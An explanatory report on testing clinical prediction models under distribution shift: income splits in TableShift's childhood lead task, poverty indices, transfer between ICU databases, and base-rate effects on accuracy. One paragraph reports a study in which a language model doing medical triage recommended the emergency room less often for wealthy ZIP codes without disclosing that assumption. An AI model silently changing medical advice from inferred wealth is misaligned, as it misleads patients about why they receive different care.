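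CDC, the agency that runs NHANES, uses 3.5 micrograms as its reference value for deciding which children need follow-up, such as a home inspection. The value is not a safety limit, because no level of exposure can be considered safe, according to *Lead in the Blood of Children*, a page of US federal statistics. The page also says CDC lowered the value from 5 to 3.5 in 2021, whereas Gardner and colleagues give the year as 2012.

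Children from poor families and children in homes built before 1978 are at higher risk of lead exposure. The split between training and test data imitates the shortage of poor families in studies that need a blood sample. The New Mexico Department of Health notes that studies have found low rates of lead testing among children in poor households, which is some evidence of this shortage. If a model is built only from children who have already been tested, its data could include too few of those at highest risk.

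The threshold of 1.3, the top of the lowest income category in NHANES, is also the usual federal limit on gross income for food stamps. The held-out group therefore includes families with incomes up to 30% above the poverty guideline. The split looks like this:

| | Better-off families (PIR of at least 1.3) | Poorer families (PIR up to 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 11,807 | 0 |
| Validation | 1,476 | 1,274 |
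| Test | 1,476 | 11,466 |

The poorer group makes up 46% of the 27,499 children, so NHANES itself has no shortage of poor families.

The shift gap is −5.12 points, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Gardner and colleagues ran twelve methods on the task, from boosted trees to large neural networks, and all twelve had the same accuracy to one decimal place. One possible reason is that the models saw too few children with elevated lead. Only about 43 of the 1,476 children in the in-distribution test set had it. If it was equally common in the training set, the models trained on about 340 such children, while the held-out test set had roughly 920.

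### The youngest children are missing

The task covers children up to 18 but has nobody aged 1 to 5, because access to their data is restricted. According to the CDC notes for the 2017 to March 2020 survey, the public file of blood lead results starts at age 6. Older surveys may be different, since EPA's *Biomonitoring Methods Lead.1976 2020* (2023) describes a blood lead indicator for ages 1 to 5 whose sources include ordinary NHANES files from 1999–2000.

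Screening matters most for these children. They absorb lead more readily than adults do and often put their hands in their mouths, and the main sources of exposure are chips and dust from old paint. The reference value also comes from this age group, as the level that 97.5% of children aged 1 to 5 fell below in the surveys from 2015 to 2018. The task therefore applies a cut-off for toddlers to older children and teenagers, and its results can't show how well a questionnaire would work for toddlers.

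Getting access to the restricted data would only partly solve the problem. The CDC file lists 1,574 children aged 1 to 5 but has lead results for only 995 (63%). Across ages 1 to 17, about 76% of examined children gave a blood sample, compared with 95% of adults. If poorer parents agree to the blood test at a different rate than other parents, an income split will lose a larger share of children from one side.

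### Lead levels fell during the survey

Gardner and colleagues list NHANES surveys from 1999 to 2017 as their source. Over those years, elevated lead became much rarer, and the difference between poor and better-off children shrank. *PHY4.B Lead in the blood of children*, a federal table, gives the share of children aged 1 to 5 with at least 3.5 micrograms per decilitre:

| Survey years | Below the poverty line | At or above the poverty line |
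|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 29.5% | 10.4% |
| 2005–2010 | 11.7% | 4.0% |
| 2011–2016 | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 2017–March 2020 | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The lead task has older children and a higher income threshold, so these rates don't apply to it directly. But if older children followed a similar trend, most of the task's elevated results come from its early years. A child from 2001 and a child from 2017 with the same answers would then have quite different risks, regardless of family income.

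A clinic that wanted to use such a questionnaire today would learn more from splitting the latest surveys by income, but few cases remain. In the 2017 to March 2020 survey, 1.4% of young children overall had elevated lead, or about 14 of the 995 with a result, so even the difference between 1.7% and 1.3% is very uncertain.

### One threshold or several income bands

A single threshold puts all the training families in one environment. Seven of the 19 methods in TableShift are designed to find patterns that hold across several training environments, so Gardner and colleagues list no results for them on this task in their main comparison. A follow-up experiment includes one of the seven, Group DRO, which gives the most weight to whichever group the model currently does worst on. If all the training children form one group, that group always gets all the weight, so the method is the same as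 ordinary training. Group DRO's accuracy was again 97.1% and 92.0%.

Researchers could hold out the same poor children and divide the remaining families into income bands, such as PIRs of 1.3 to 2, 2 to 3.5 and above 3.5, so that all the methods could run. But the three bands would contain about 340 children with elevated lead in total, probably with the fewest in the richest band, and a method can't learn much about differences between bands from so few cases.

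The position of the threshold matters too. In an invented survey of 1,000 children, elevated lead becomes less common as income rises:

| PIR | Children | Children with elevated lead |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.0 | 250 | 25 |
| Above 1.0, up to 1.3 | 100 | 7 |
| Above 1.3, up to 2.0 | 200 | 10 |
| Above 2.0 | 450 | 9 |

Three thresholds would divide the same children as follows:

| Threshold | Held-out children | Elevated lead in held-out group | Training children | Elevated lead in training group |
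|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 250 | 25 (10.0%) | 750 | 26 (3.5%) |
| 1.3 | 350 | 32 (9.1%) | 650 | 19 (2.9%) |
| 2.0 | 550 | 42 (7.6%) | 450 | 9 (2.0%) |

A child whose family has a PIR of 1.2 is in the training group at a threshold of 1.0 and in the held-out group at 1.3. Raising the threshold makes the held-out group larger and less poor on average. It also reduces the number of cases (children with elevated lead) in the training group, from 26 at the lowest threshold to 9 at the highest. A larger shift gap at 2.0 than at 1.0 could come from that loss of cases and have little to do with poverty. Researchers comparing thresholds should keep the number of training children, and preferably the number of cases, the same.

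An income threshold creates a further problem if income is also one of the model's inputs. A decision tree's cut-points come from the training data, so if every training family has a PIR of at least 1.3, the tree can't learn a cut-point at 0.8. It will make the same prediction for a family at 0.4 as for one at 1.3 with the same other answers, even if risk rises steeply below 1.3.

### Dollars, missing answers and survey weights

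Some studies group patients by income in dollars. *Genetic and Survey Data Improves Performance of Machine Learning Model* (2023) tests a model for long COVID on US patients with incomes above $50,000 and on those with $50,000 or less. This split is simple, but it puts a person living alone on $48,000 in the lower group and a family of six on $52,000 in the higher one. A fixed dollar threshold works particularly badly for data that cover 20 years, because $50,000 bought much more in 1999 than in 2017. The PIR adjusts for both family size and the year.

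Some families decline to answer income questions, so their children have no PIR. Researchers can drop these children, estimate their income from other answers or treat them as a separate group. Gardner and colleagues don't mention them in describing the lead task. A check for "PIR is 1.3 or less" usually returns "false" for a blank, so careless code could easily put every child with unknown income in the better-off group.

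The description doesn't mention survey weights either. NHANES selects people from some groups at higher rates than others, then gives each participant a weight, roughly the number of people in the country they represent. Suppose a held-out test set has 600 city children who each represent 1,000 people and 400 rural children who each represent 3,000 (invented figures). If a model is right for 90% of the city children and 95% of the rural ones, its accuracy is 92% in the sample and 93.3% with the weights. The unweighted figure is enough for a benchmark that only ranks methods, but researchers need the weighted one to make a claim about poor children in the United States.

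The standard error of 0.5 points for the lead task is probably too small, because it comes from the usual formula, which treats every child as an independent random draw. NHANES planned only 30 locations for its 2019–2020 survey, according to CDC, and children from the same location may have similarly old housing and water pipes. CDC recommends a calculation that takes the locations into account.

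### Household and neighbourhood measures

Hospitals seldom record income, but they usually know where a patient lives. Many clinical studies therefore use the Area Deprivation Index (ADI), which combines census data on income, education, employment and housing. The standard version ranks small US neighbourhoods, called census block groups, from 1 (least deprived) to 100 (most deprived). Other versions have the same name, such as the one *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia* (2024) calculates from 17 variables for census tracts, which are larger.

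Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, compared the ADI with HOUSES, an index that uses four facts about a person's own home. They applied both to the same 3,041 older people in Olmsted County, Minnesota, and counted how many had low socioeconomic status:

| Definition of low status | People | Of whom developed dementia |
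|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter on HOUSES | 652 (21%) | 146 |
| National ADI of 76 to 100 | 129 (4%) | 35 |
| State ADI of 8 to 10 | 774 (25%) | 202 |

Few neighbourhoods in the county rank among the most deprived in the country, so a test set based on the national Area Deprivation Index (ADI) would have only 129 people, too few for a useful held-out test. Using the state ranking gives six times as many people, but their neighbourhoods are deprived only by Minnesota's standards.

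Dividing a sample into its own quartiles guarantees groups of similar size but raises the same problem. *Association of Neighborhood Deprivation with Stage at Diagnosis and Treatment Delay*, a study of breast cancer in Philadelphia, uses quartiles because 8,260 patients had an ADI below 50 and only 2,848 had one above 50. Its most deprived quarter starts at an ADI of about 50, the middle of the national scale. A patient with an ADI of 60 would fall in that quarter but would count as well off in Liu and colleagues' national split.

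Neighbourhood indices also vary between countries. *Myocardial fibrosis and tissue alterations predict cardiovascular outcomes in chronic kidney disease* explains that the British Townsend index combines unemployment, overcrowding, car ownership and home ownership. The index is one of the inputs to QRISK3, a British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke. For *Transmural collaborative care model for the review of antipsychotics* (2024), researchers in the Netherlands wanted to use QRISK3 but had no Townsend scores, so they entered zero, roughly the British average, for everyone. As a result, the score no longer reflected whether a patient lived in a rich or poor area. The researchers also reported a version with a substitute value.

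An area index describes a patient's neighbours as much as the patient, and inferring a patient's circumstances from their area can cause harm. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), a language model received the same symptoms with different ZIP codes. It recommended the emergency room less often for wealthy ZIP codes, only 58% to 72% of the time. This difference might be defensible because people in poor areas may have no other quick way to see a doctor. The paper argues, however, that the patients had said nothing about being unable to pay, and that the model changed its advice without mentioning its assumption.

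Some studies give one index value to a whole hospital. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* describes each hospital in a Tennessee network this way: a city teaching hospital and two smaller hospitals in mostly rural areas. If a model did worse at the more deprived sites, the cause could be poverty, rural life or the hospitals' equipment and record-keeping.

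### What clinical studies have found

In Liu and colleagues' dementia study, the models usually made more errors for people of low status. To measure error, the researchers averaged the share of people with dementia whom a model missed and the share of people without it whom the model flagged. They then created artificial low-status patients by blending the records of similar real ones, and added them to the training data. This tended to narrow the difference in error between groups defined by the index used for balancing, but sometimes widened the difference between groups defined by another index. Testing a model with one measure of poverty is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with another.

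Two earlier US studies differ on whether models perform worse for poorer patients. *Development of a Multilevel Model to Identify Patients at Risk for Delay* (2023) describes a model that predicts which cancer patients will start treatment late. Its AUC was 0.665 for patients in the most disadvantaged fifth of neighbourhoods and 0.713 overall, but the 95% interval for the disadvantaged group runs from 0.563 to 0.757, so there may be no real difference. The long COVID model performed much better for poorer patients, with an AUC of 0.947 for people with incomes up to $50,000 and 0.841 for those with higher incomes.

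British researchers can use national deprivation indices that cover every postcode, and their recent studies are larger. None of the following examples holds out the deprived patients:

- In Wales, *Deriving the anticholinergic medication index for delirium and falls in older people* (2026) tests a model on a new population, divided into fifths by deprivation. Hospital admissions were 7% more common than predicted overall. The model underestimated risk slightly more in the most deprived fifth.
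- *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention* (2025) compares deprivation groups among patients from areas that were not in the training data. Overall AUCs there were 0.736 for men and 0.775 for women, moderately lower than in the original areas.
- In Scotland, *Supporting long-term condition management* (2024) compares tenths of the national index for a model of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease common among smokers. More than 55% of the training patients lived in the two most deprived tenths.

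The Scottish figure is a useful check on the reasoning behind the lead task because it shows that poor people can be the majority in the medical records of a disease that mainly affects them, even though they may be scarce in studies that recruit volunteers. For a COPD model in Scotland, well-off patients are the group most at risk of being too small.

The closest clinical design to a held-out test comes from an older and much smaller study, *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2021), which describes models for COPD, asthma and allergic rhinitis. The COPD model was more accurate for high-status patients than for low-status patients, and the other two showed no significant difference. The researchers then trained models on 140 patients at a time, of whom 50%, 37.5%, 25% or 12.5% had low status, and repeated this 1,000 times with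 different patients. They always tested the models on 58 patients, half from each group.

Unlike the lead task, this design separates the effect of who is in the training data from the effect of how much data there is, because the total number of training patients stays the same. Even the most unequal mix included about 17 low-status patients. A fifth mix with none would have made it a true held-out test, although with only 29 low-status patients to test on, each one would count for more than 3 percentage points of accuracy.

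## What happens when a model is tested on hospitals it has not seen?

Models usually rank patients less well at a new hospital, but the size of the loss varies a lot. Between US hospitals in the eICU database, the typical loss in AUC is about 0.02, and it almost disappears when researchers group the hospitals by region. Between a German hospital and a Boston one, models that predict death typically lose 0.06 to 0.12. In one dataset from two hospitals, researchers found no drop.

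*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a systematic review, found that only 84 of 572 studies of intensive care models (14.8%) tested them on outside data. Of those 84 studies, 67 used MIMIC, a dataset from a single hospital in Boston, which means much of the evidence about new hospitals depends on that one hospital.

### Ways to divide hospitals

The most direct approach is to treat each hospital as its own environment, but many hospitals have too few patients for this. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) excluded every eICU hospital with fewer than 500 usable stays. This and other exclusions left 46 of the 208 hospitals. The results therefore describe larger hospitals, although smaller ones have more reason to want a model built elsewhere.

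Researchers can also group hospitals by region, number of beds or teaching status. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tried all of these with eICU. Groups contain more patients than single hospitals, but they can hide a bad result at one hospital. If a model is right for 92% of patients at one hospital and 78% at another of the same size, the accuracy for the two together is 85%. Grouping is also harder when labels are missing. Some eICU hospitals have no recorded region, and *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* put them in a fifth group called "missing", which has no geographical meaning.

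A third option is to train on one database and test on another. This allows comparisons between countries, but researchers first have to match the variables and units. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) uses four whole databases as environments: AUMCdb from the Netherlands, HiRID from Switzerland, and eICU and MIMIC-IV from the United States, so all the hospitals in eICU count as one environment.

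### What differs between hospitals

Hospitals differ in the kinds of patients they treat. The median age was 65 in all four of Rockenschaub and colleagues' databases, but 72% of the Dutch stays were surgical and 79% of the eICU stays were medical. Among the stays they used to predict death, 15.8% of the Dutch patients died in intensive care, compared with 5.5% in eICU.

Hospitals also differ in how they treat patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose protocol for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, requires a fixed set of tests. A model can learn to detect those tests instead of the illness. It will then perform well at that hospital but worse at one with a different protocol.

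How often staff take a measurement can also carry information. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, compared Boston's MIMIC-IV records with those from the university hospital in Dresden, Germany. Lactate, a blood test that doctors often use to judge how ill a patient is, was missing for 40% of patients in Boston and 0.3% in Dresden. A lactate result in Boston may indicate that staff were worried about the patient, but nearly everyone in Dresden has one, so its presence there means little. The pattern is reversed for breathing rate, which was missing for 0.2% of patients in Boston and 42% in Dresden.

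The same measurement can mean different things at different hospitals. Dresden's records appear to list patients who breathe ordinary air as receiving 21% oxygen, and the average recorded value there was 31%, compared with 55% in Boston. Less oxygen predicted a lower risk of death in models trained in Dresden but a higher risk in models trained in Boston. This is a concept shift in the recorded data, although oxygen presumably affects patients the same way in both cities.

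Hospitals' software also records data differently. For example, Bohlen and colleagues had to convert glucose from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre. A normal reading of 5 in the first unit is about 90 in the second, so a model given unconverted values would treat healthy patients as if they had almost no blood sugar. Researchers normally correct such problems before they test a model, so published gaps in performance between hospitals mostly exclude their effects.

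### From one eICU hospital to another

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann split their 46 hospitals evenly into training and test sets. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up each patient's weighted inputs, to predict death in hospital. Its 82 inputs included vital signs and laboratory results from around the first day, but no treatments.

The model had an AUC of 0.854 in cross-validation on the training hospitals. At the held-out hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and the average was slightly lower than in cross-validation.

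Some of this range comes from chance. At a hospital with 500 stays and 40 deaths, a model with a true AUC of 0.85 could easily score anywhere from 0.77 to 0.93. The best result is close to what chance could produce, but the worst is harder to explain that way.

Johnson and colleagues also trained local models for comparison. At the largest test hospital, number 73 in the database, a model trained on 200 local patients had an AUC of 0.614. With 2,400 local patients it reached 0.796, still below the 0.849 of the model trained on the other hospitals. Two more hospitals showed a similar pattern, so at these three hospitals the much larger amount of outside data was more useful than local data.

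Singh and colleagues removed this advantage by giving every model the same amount of data. They took the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays, drew 1,631 stays from each, and trained a separate model at each hospital with 14 inputs from an established severity score. Then they tested every model at the other hospitals and repeated the process with 100 random samples. They did the same for four regions, with 5,000 stays from each:

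| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC at the new site | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Median shift gap in AUC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Middle half of the shift gaps | −0.065 to 0.032 | −0.017 to 0.016 |
| Median calibration slope | 0.853 | 0.968 |

In at least a quarter of the cases where a model was tested at another hospital, the AUC rose by 0.032 or more. Models trained at hospital 73 did much worse than the rest, with a median gap of −0.087, although Johnson and colleagues had found that a model trained elsewhere worked well at hospital 73.

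The in-distribution scores are noisy, though. Singh and colleagues kept 10% of each hospital's sample for this test, or about 163 patients. If 7% of them died, the test included about 11 deaths, which gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.08. Random error could therefore account for much of the variation in the hospital gaps.

The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are too extreme. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower value means the model gives high-risk patients too high a risk and low-risk patients too low a risk. Training on few patients often causes this. The regional models were trained on about three times as much data as the hospital models, which probably explains some of their better calibration. Mixing hospitals may also have helped.

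A model's AUC can also stay stable while its performance changes for particular groups of patients. Singh and colleagues compared the share of deaths that a model missed among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients with the share among everyone else. The median difference was 9.3 percentage points when models moved between hospitals and 4.0 when they moved between regions. These figures ignore which group had the higher share, so random error pushes them upwards, and some hospitals had few patients to compare. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, of whom perhaps five died.

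### From four eICU regions to Boston

Singh and colleagues' regional tests used data from one monitoring service. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) trained models on the four eICU regions and tested them on MIMIC-III, whose hospital is outside that service. The models predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care.

The data consisted of 784 observations from eICU and 67 from MIMIC-III. The inputs were 17 measurements and patient details, such as age, blood pressure and earlier heart rate, plus 14 markers for missing values. Since the outcome is a number, the error measure was the mean squared error (MSE), which is the difference between the predicted and actual heart rate, squared and averaged over patients.

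The study's purpose was to test DRIG, a method that penalises a model for having larger errors in some regions than in others. In simplified form, it minimises

lowest regional error + γ × (average regional error − lowest regional error)

If a model has errors of 80, 90, 100 and 110 in four equally weighted regions, the lowest error is 80 and the average is 95, a difference of 15. With γ = 1 the total is 80 + 1 × 15 = 95, so the method is the same as ordinary regression on the pooled data. With γ = 5 the total is 80 + 5 × 15 = 155, and training puts more weight on reducing the errors in the worse regions.

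DRIG had lower error in Boston than ordinary regression and two other methods, anchor regression and Group DRO, neither of which improved on ordinary regression. DRIG also did better on the patients with the largest errors. Shen and colleagues present these results as graphs of the error in MIMIC-III and don't report the error on new patients from the eICU regions, so the study does not give a shift gap.

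An error estimate from 67 test patients is very uncertain. If a model had an MSE of 100, or a typical error of 10 beats per minute, the 95% confidence interval for the MSE would run from about 73 to 145, assuming normally distributed errors. One patient whose heart rate the model missed by 40 beats per minute would add 1,600 ÷ 67, or about 24, to the MSE.

Comparisons between methods are more reliable than this suggests because all the methods predict the same 67 heart rates. A few unusual patients could still decide which method comes first, especially if the methods perform similarly. The study is reasonable evidence that DRIG can help in at least one real case, but much weaker evidence about the size of the benefit or how heart rate models usually perform at new hospitals. More patients from Boston would help estimate the error more precisely, but the test would still cover only one hospital.

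The patients may also be unusual. The 784 observations equal about 0.4% of the number of stays in eICU, and any patient whose heart rate was recorded for the full outcome period must have stayed in intensive care for about three days.

### From one database to another

The largest losses in performance appear when a model is trained on one database and tested on another. Rockenschaub and colleagues used 311,400 stays to train neural networks to predict three outcomes: death in intensive care, and the onset of acute kidney injury or of sepsis within six hours. The AUC fell most, by 0.21, when a kidney injury model trained on the Dutch data was tested on eICU. Models trained on MIMIC-IV or eICU tended to transfer better, especially between those two databases.

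They also trained models on three databases together and tested them on the fourth. The table compares some of these with models trained on the same database as the test patients:

| Outcome and test database | AUC, trained on the same database | AUC, trained on the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 | −0.051 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 | −0.028 |
| Kidney injury, HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 | −0.143 |
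| Kidney injury, AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 | −0.029 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 | −0.030 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 | −0.029 |

Each difference compares two models on the same database, so it measures the performance lost by training on a different database, not a shift gap. The smaller differences are only approximate, because the ranges for the same-database scores differ by up to about 0.02 in the paper's abstract.

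The models trained on three databases usually did about as well as the best model trained on a single one. This is useful because a new hospital can't know in advance which single database would suit it best.

A shift gap can be positive even when a local model would be much better. In one of Rockenschaub and colleagues' examples, a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUC of 0.749 there and 0.769 in MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital. The gap was +0.020, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 on the same hospital's data. The eICU model's AUC rose only because sepsis was easier to predict in Boston. The researchers therefore recommend training a comparison model at the new hospital whenever there is enough data.

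### Between Dresden and Boston

Bohlen and colleagues tested transfers in both directions between Dresden and Boston, with 28 routine measurements and patient details as inputs. They deliberately left out medications and other treatment choices, which are more likely to differ between hospitals. They compared six kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and every one lost some AUC on every task:

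| Task | Loss from Dresden to Boston | Loss from Boston to Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.065 to 0.115 | 0.061 to 0.102 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 0.008 to 0.089 | 0.150 to 0.201 |
| Return to intensive care within 72 hours | 0.012 to 0.096 | 0.043 to 0.092 |

The direction of transfer between hospitals can matter a lot when models predict length of stay. XGBoost lost the most, falling from 0.784 in Boston to about 0.58 in Dresden. The best model trained in Dresden reached only 0.737 there, so roughly 0.05 of the fall seems to come from Dresden's stays being harder to predict and 0.15 from training in Boston. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that the two hospitals decide differently how long patients stay. The Dresden data also cover only surgical and anaesthetic intensive care, while the Boston data cover five units.

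The researchers describe readmission as the task that transfers most consistently, but its models already scored low in Boston, so their scores had little room to fall. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.646 there and about 0.55 in Dresden, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Logistic regression usually lost the least performance at the new hospital, and the neural network often lost the most. An explainable boosting machine predicted death best at the new hospital, whichever of the two hospitals the models were trained on. This kind of model can learn a curve for each input, but it adds the effects together so that people can inspect them. The more flexible models probably learned more patterns that held only at the hospital where they were trained.

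Outside data also stopped helping once a fairly small amount of local data was available. Bohlen and colleagues trained models to predict death among patients in Dresden, with and without data from 55,832 extra patients in Boston. The Boston data helped when there were few Dresden patients to train on, but Dresden data alone gave better results from about 500 patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for the explainable boosting machine and 4,250 for XGBoost.

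The Dresden result looks like the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues found, where 2,400 local patients were not enough to match a model from other hospitals. The outside data most likely explain the difference. Hospital 73 received a model trained on many US hospitals in the same monitoring service, while Dresden received data from one hospital in another country. A hospital deciding whether to use an outside model should probably care more about where the data came from than about the number of patients.

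### Two hospitals with no shift gap

In one of the tasks Gardner and colleagues designed for TableShift, a model predicts from intensive care records whether sepsis will begin within six hours. PhysioNet, which shares medical data for research, released the records publicly for a competition. They cover over 60,000 patients from two hospitals, with up to 40 measurements for each hour.

When Gardner and colleagues split the data by hospital, their tuned models were no less accurate at the hospital they had not seen. The researchers wanted tasks where accuracy drops, so they split the patients by time in intensive care. Models trained on stays of up to 47 hours were 6.05 percentage points less accurate on longer stays. For this prediction, time in intensive care affected accuracy more than which of the two hospitals the patient was in.

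The result is a real but limited counterexample. It covers only two hospitals, and the data from the competition's third hospital, which would have made a better test, is not public. Gardner and colleagues also measured accuracy, which can stay the same even if a model gets worse at ranking patients, particularly when the outcome is rare. Sepsis, for example, began in only 5.2% of stays in Rockenschaub and colleagues' data.

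### Many hospitals but no hospital split

A dataset that covers many hospitals doesn't always allow a test on a new hospital. TableShift's readmission task uses records from 1999 to 2008 from 130 US hospitals and other facilities. All the patients had diabetes and stayed for 1 to 14 days, and the model predicts whether they will return within 30 days. The inputs include laboratory tests, medications and earlier visits.

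The public file doesn't identify the facility, so researchers can't hold one out. Gardner and colleagues instead split the admissions by source, meaning how the patient came to hospital, such as by a doctor's referral or a transfer. They tried holding out various sources and chose the emergency room, which left 20 others for training. The shift gap was −5.94 points (standard error 0.2).

That gap is weak evidence of how a model would perform at new hospitals, because the same hospital can have patients on both sides of the split. It mostly measures the difference between people who arrive in an emergency and people who arrive by another route. As with insurance, the same person could also be on both sides, because the route can change from one admission to the next.

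### Why a new hospital may not cause a drop

Data can differ clearly between hospitals without a model performing worse. Singh and colleagues found statistically significant differences in the data between every pair of the ten hospitals they studied, but the size of these differences correlated only weakly with changes in AUC or calibration.

Some differences between hospitals affect all patients equally. If one hospital's thermometers read 0.3 degrees too high, a logistic regression will shift every patient's score by the same amount, so the patients' ranking and the AUC stay the same. The predicted risks will be slightly wrong, but the hospital can correct them with a small amount of local data. The oxygen records in Dresden are more harmful because the recording practice probably affects only patients who breathe ordinary air, which changes their ranking relative to other patients.

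The variety of the training data matters too. Rockenschaub and colleagues report that *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization* found that ordinary models already worked well across eICU regions, and that a follow-up study by Spathis and Hyland also struggled to find eICU groups on which models failed. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that eICU has so many hospitals that the training data nearly always include one similar to the test hospital. Singh and colleagues found small regional gaps, which fits this explanation. A model trained on eICU could still fail at a hospital unlike any in the dataset.

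The choice of inputs can also prevent a drop in performance. Johnson and colleagues used no treatment data, so their model had fewer local habits to learn from. Bohlen and colleagues also left out treatments, but their models' performance still dropped, even though the patients in Dresden and Boston were similar, with input ranges that overlapped by more than 90%.

Albumin, a blood protein, shows how this can happen. Its average was 3.16 in Boston and 2.98 in Dresden, so a simple comparison would find little difference. But models trained in Boston associated more albumin with a lower risk of death, in line with medical research, while models trained in Dresden associated it with a higher risk. Bohlen and colleagues recommend plotting how a model uses each input before a hospital adopts it, which doesn't require the training data. Such plots would reveal the albumin problem but not fully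 explain why the more complex models lost more performance than the simple ones.

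## How much of a measured drop is only a change in how common the outcome is?

The answer differs a lot between tasks. In TableShift's childhood lead task, the higher base rate among poorer children is enough to explain the whole drop in accuracy. For deaths in intensive care, a difference in base rate can explain part of the drop. For length of stay, it might explain all of the drop or almost none.

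Gardner and colleagues publish the base rate in each test set as well as the accuracy of each model. This makes it possible to compare their models with a rule that gives every patient the more common outcome. The rule's accuracy, or majority-class accuracy, is simply the share of patients who have that outcome. If 12.4% of patients die, predicting survival for everyone is right 87.6% of the time. The table compares the change in majority-class accuracy with the main shift gap for five clinical tasks:

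| Task | Base rate, in-distribution | Base rate, held-out | Majority-class accuracy | Change (points) | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead | 2.9% | 8.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Sepsis | 1.2% | 7.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% | −6.3 | −6.1 |
| Death in hospital | 8.5% | 12.4% | 91.5% → 87.6% | −3.9 | −6.3 |
| Length of stay | 39.8% | 45.6% | 60.2% → 54.4% | −5.8 | −3.4 |
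| Readmission | 41.6% | 49.4% | 58.4% → 50.6% | −7.8 | −5.9 |

The lead and sepsis gaps are almost the same as the change in majority-class accuracy. In the sepsis task, 11 of the 12 methods scored 98.8% and 92.5%, exactly what they would get by never predicting sepsis. This weakens the evidence from the hospital split of the same data, where accuracy did not drop. If those models hardly ever predicted sepsis either, the result may only mean that sepsis was about equally common at the two hospitals.

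Matching accuracies suggest, but don't prove, that the models made the same prediction for everyone. A lead model that flagged 20 children, 10 of them correctly, would have the same accuracy as one that flagged nobody. At least two models probably flagged someone. The confidence intervals for CatBoost and XGBoost on the poorer children start at 91.4%, while those of the other ten methods start at 91.5%, so the numbers of correct predictions can't have been quite the same.

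Even a model that never flags anyone may have learned something useful. To maximise accuracy, it should predict elevated lead only for a child whose risk is above 50%. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, reuse TableShift's data and list only seven inputs for the lead task. With so little information and a base rate of 2.9%, there may be no child with a risk that high. The model could still estimate one child's risk at 1% and another's at 15%. That distinction would help a clinic that wanted to test every child above 5%, but it would not raise the model's accuracy.

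### What a better model would lose

A model that finds some of the patients with the outcome is less sensitive to the base rate than the majority-class rule. Its accuracy depends on its sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom it flags) and its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom it doesn't flag). If π is the base rate,

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

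If the base rate changes from π₁ to π₂ and the other two stay the same, accuracy changes by

(π₂ − π₁) × (sensitivity − specificity)

The rule that predicts survival for everyone has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its accuracy falls by one point for every point that the base rate rises. The accuracy of a model with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98% falls by 0.58 points. In the mortality task, the base rate rises by 3.9 points, so the rule would lose 3.9 points of accuracy and this model about 2.3.

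TableShift's results tables give accuracy but not sensitivity or specificity. Accuracy alone still limits how much of a drop the base rate can explain. In the mortality task, LightGBM was right for 94.6% of the in-distribution patients, 3.1 points above majority-class accuracy. Even with no false alarms, it must have correctly predicted death for at least 3.1% of these patients. Since 8.5% of them died, its sensitivity was at least 36%. The 3.9-point rise in the base rate could therefore have lowered its accuracy by at most 3.9 × (1 − 0.36) = 2.5 points. At least 3.8 points of its 6.3-point drop would have to come from lower sensitivity or specificity among the Medicare and Medicaid patients. The base rate could explain up to 3.0 of the 4.2 points for CatBoost and up to 3.3 of the 4.5 points for XGBoost.

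The same calculation for length of stay gives a limit of 4.2 points for CatBoost, which is more than the 3.6 points it lost. But if CatBoost's sensitivity and specificity were both 71%, the change in base rate would have had no effect on its accuracy. A count of correct and false alarms in each test set would show how much of the drop came from the base rate.

### The margin over majority-class accuracy

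A simpler check is to subtract majority-class accuracy from the model's accuracy in each test set. The table also expresses this margin as a share of the errors that the majority-class rule makes:

| Task and model | Margin, in-distribution (points) | Margin, held-out (points) | Share of the rule's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, CatBoost | 1.9 | 1.6 | 22% → 13% |
| Death, LightGBM | 3.1 | 0.7 | 36% → 6% |
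| Death, XGBoost | 1.2 | 0.6 | 14% → 5% |
| Length of stay, CatBoost | 10.8 | 13.0 | 27% → 29% |
| Length of stay, LightGBM | 8.7 | 11.1 | 22% → 24% |
| Length of stay, XGBoost | 10.8 | 12.5 | 27% → 27% |

On the held-out patients in the mortality task, LightGBM is barely better than predicting survival for everyone. For length of stay, all three models were less accurate on Medicare patients than on patients like those in their training data, but they beat predicting the most common outcome for everyone by a larger margin.

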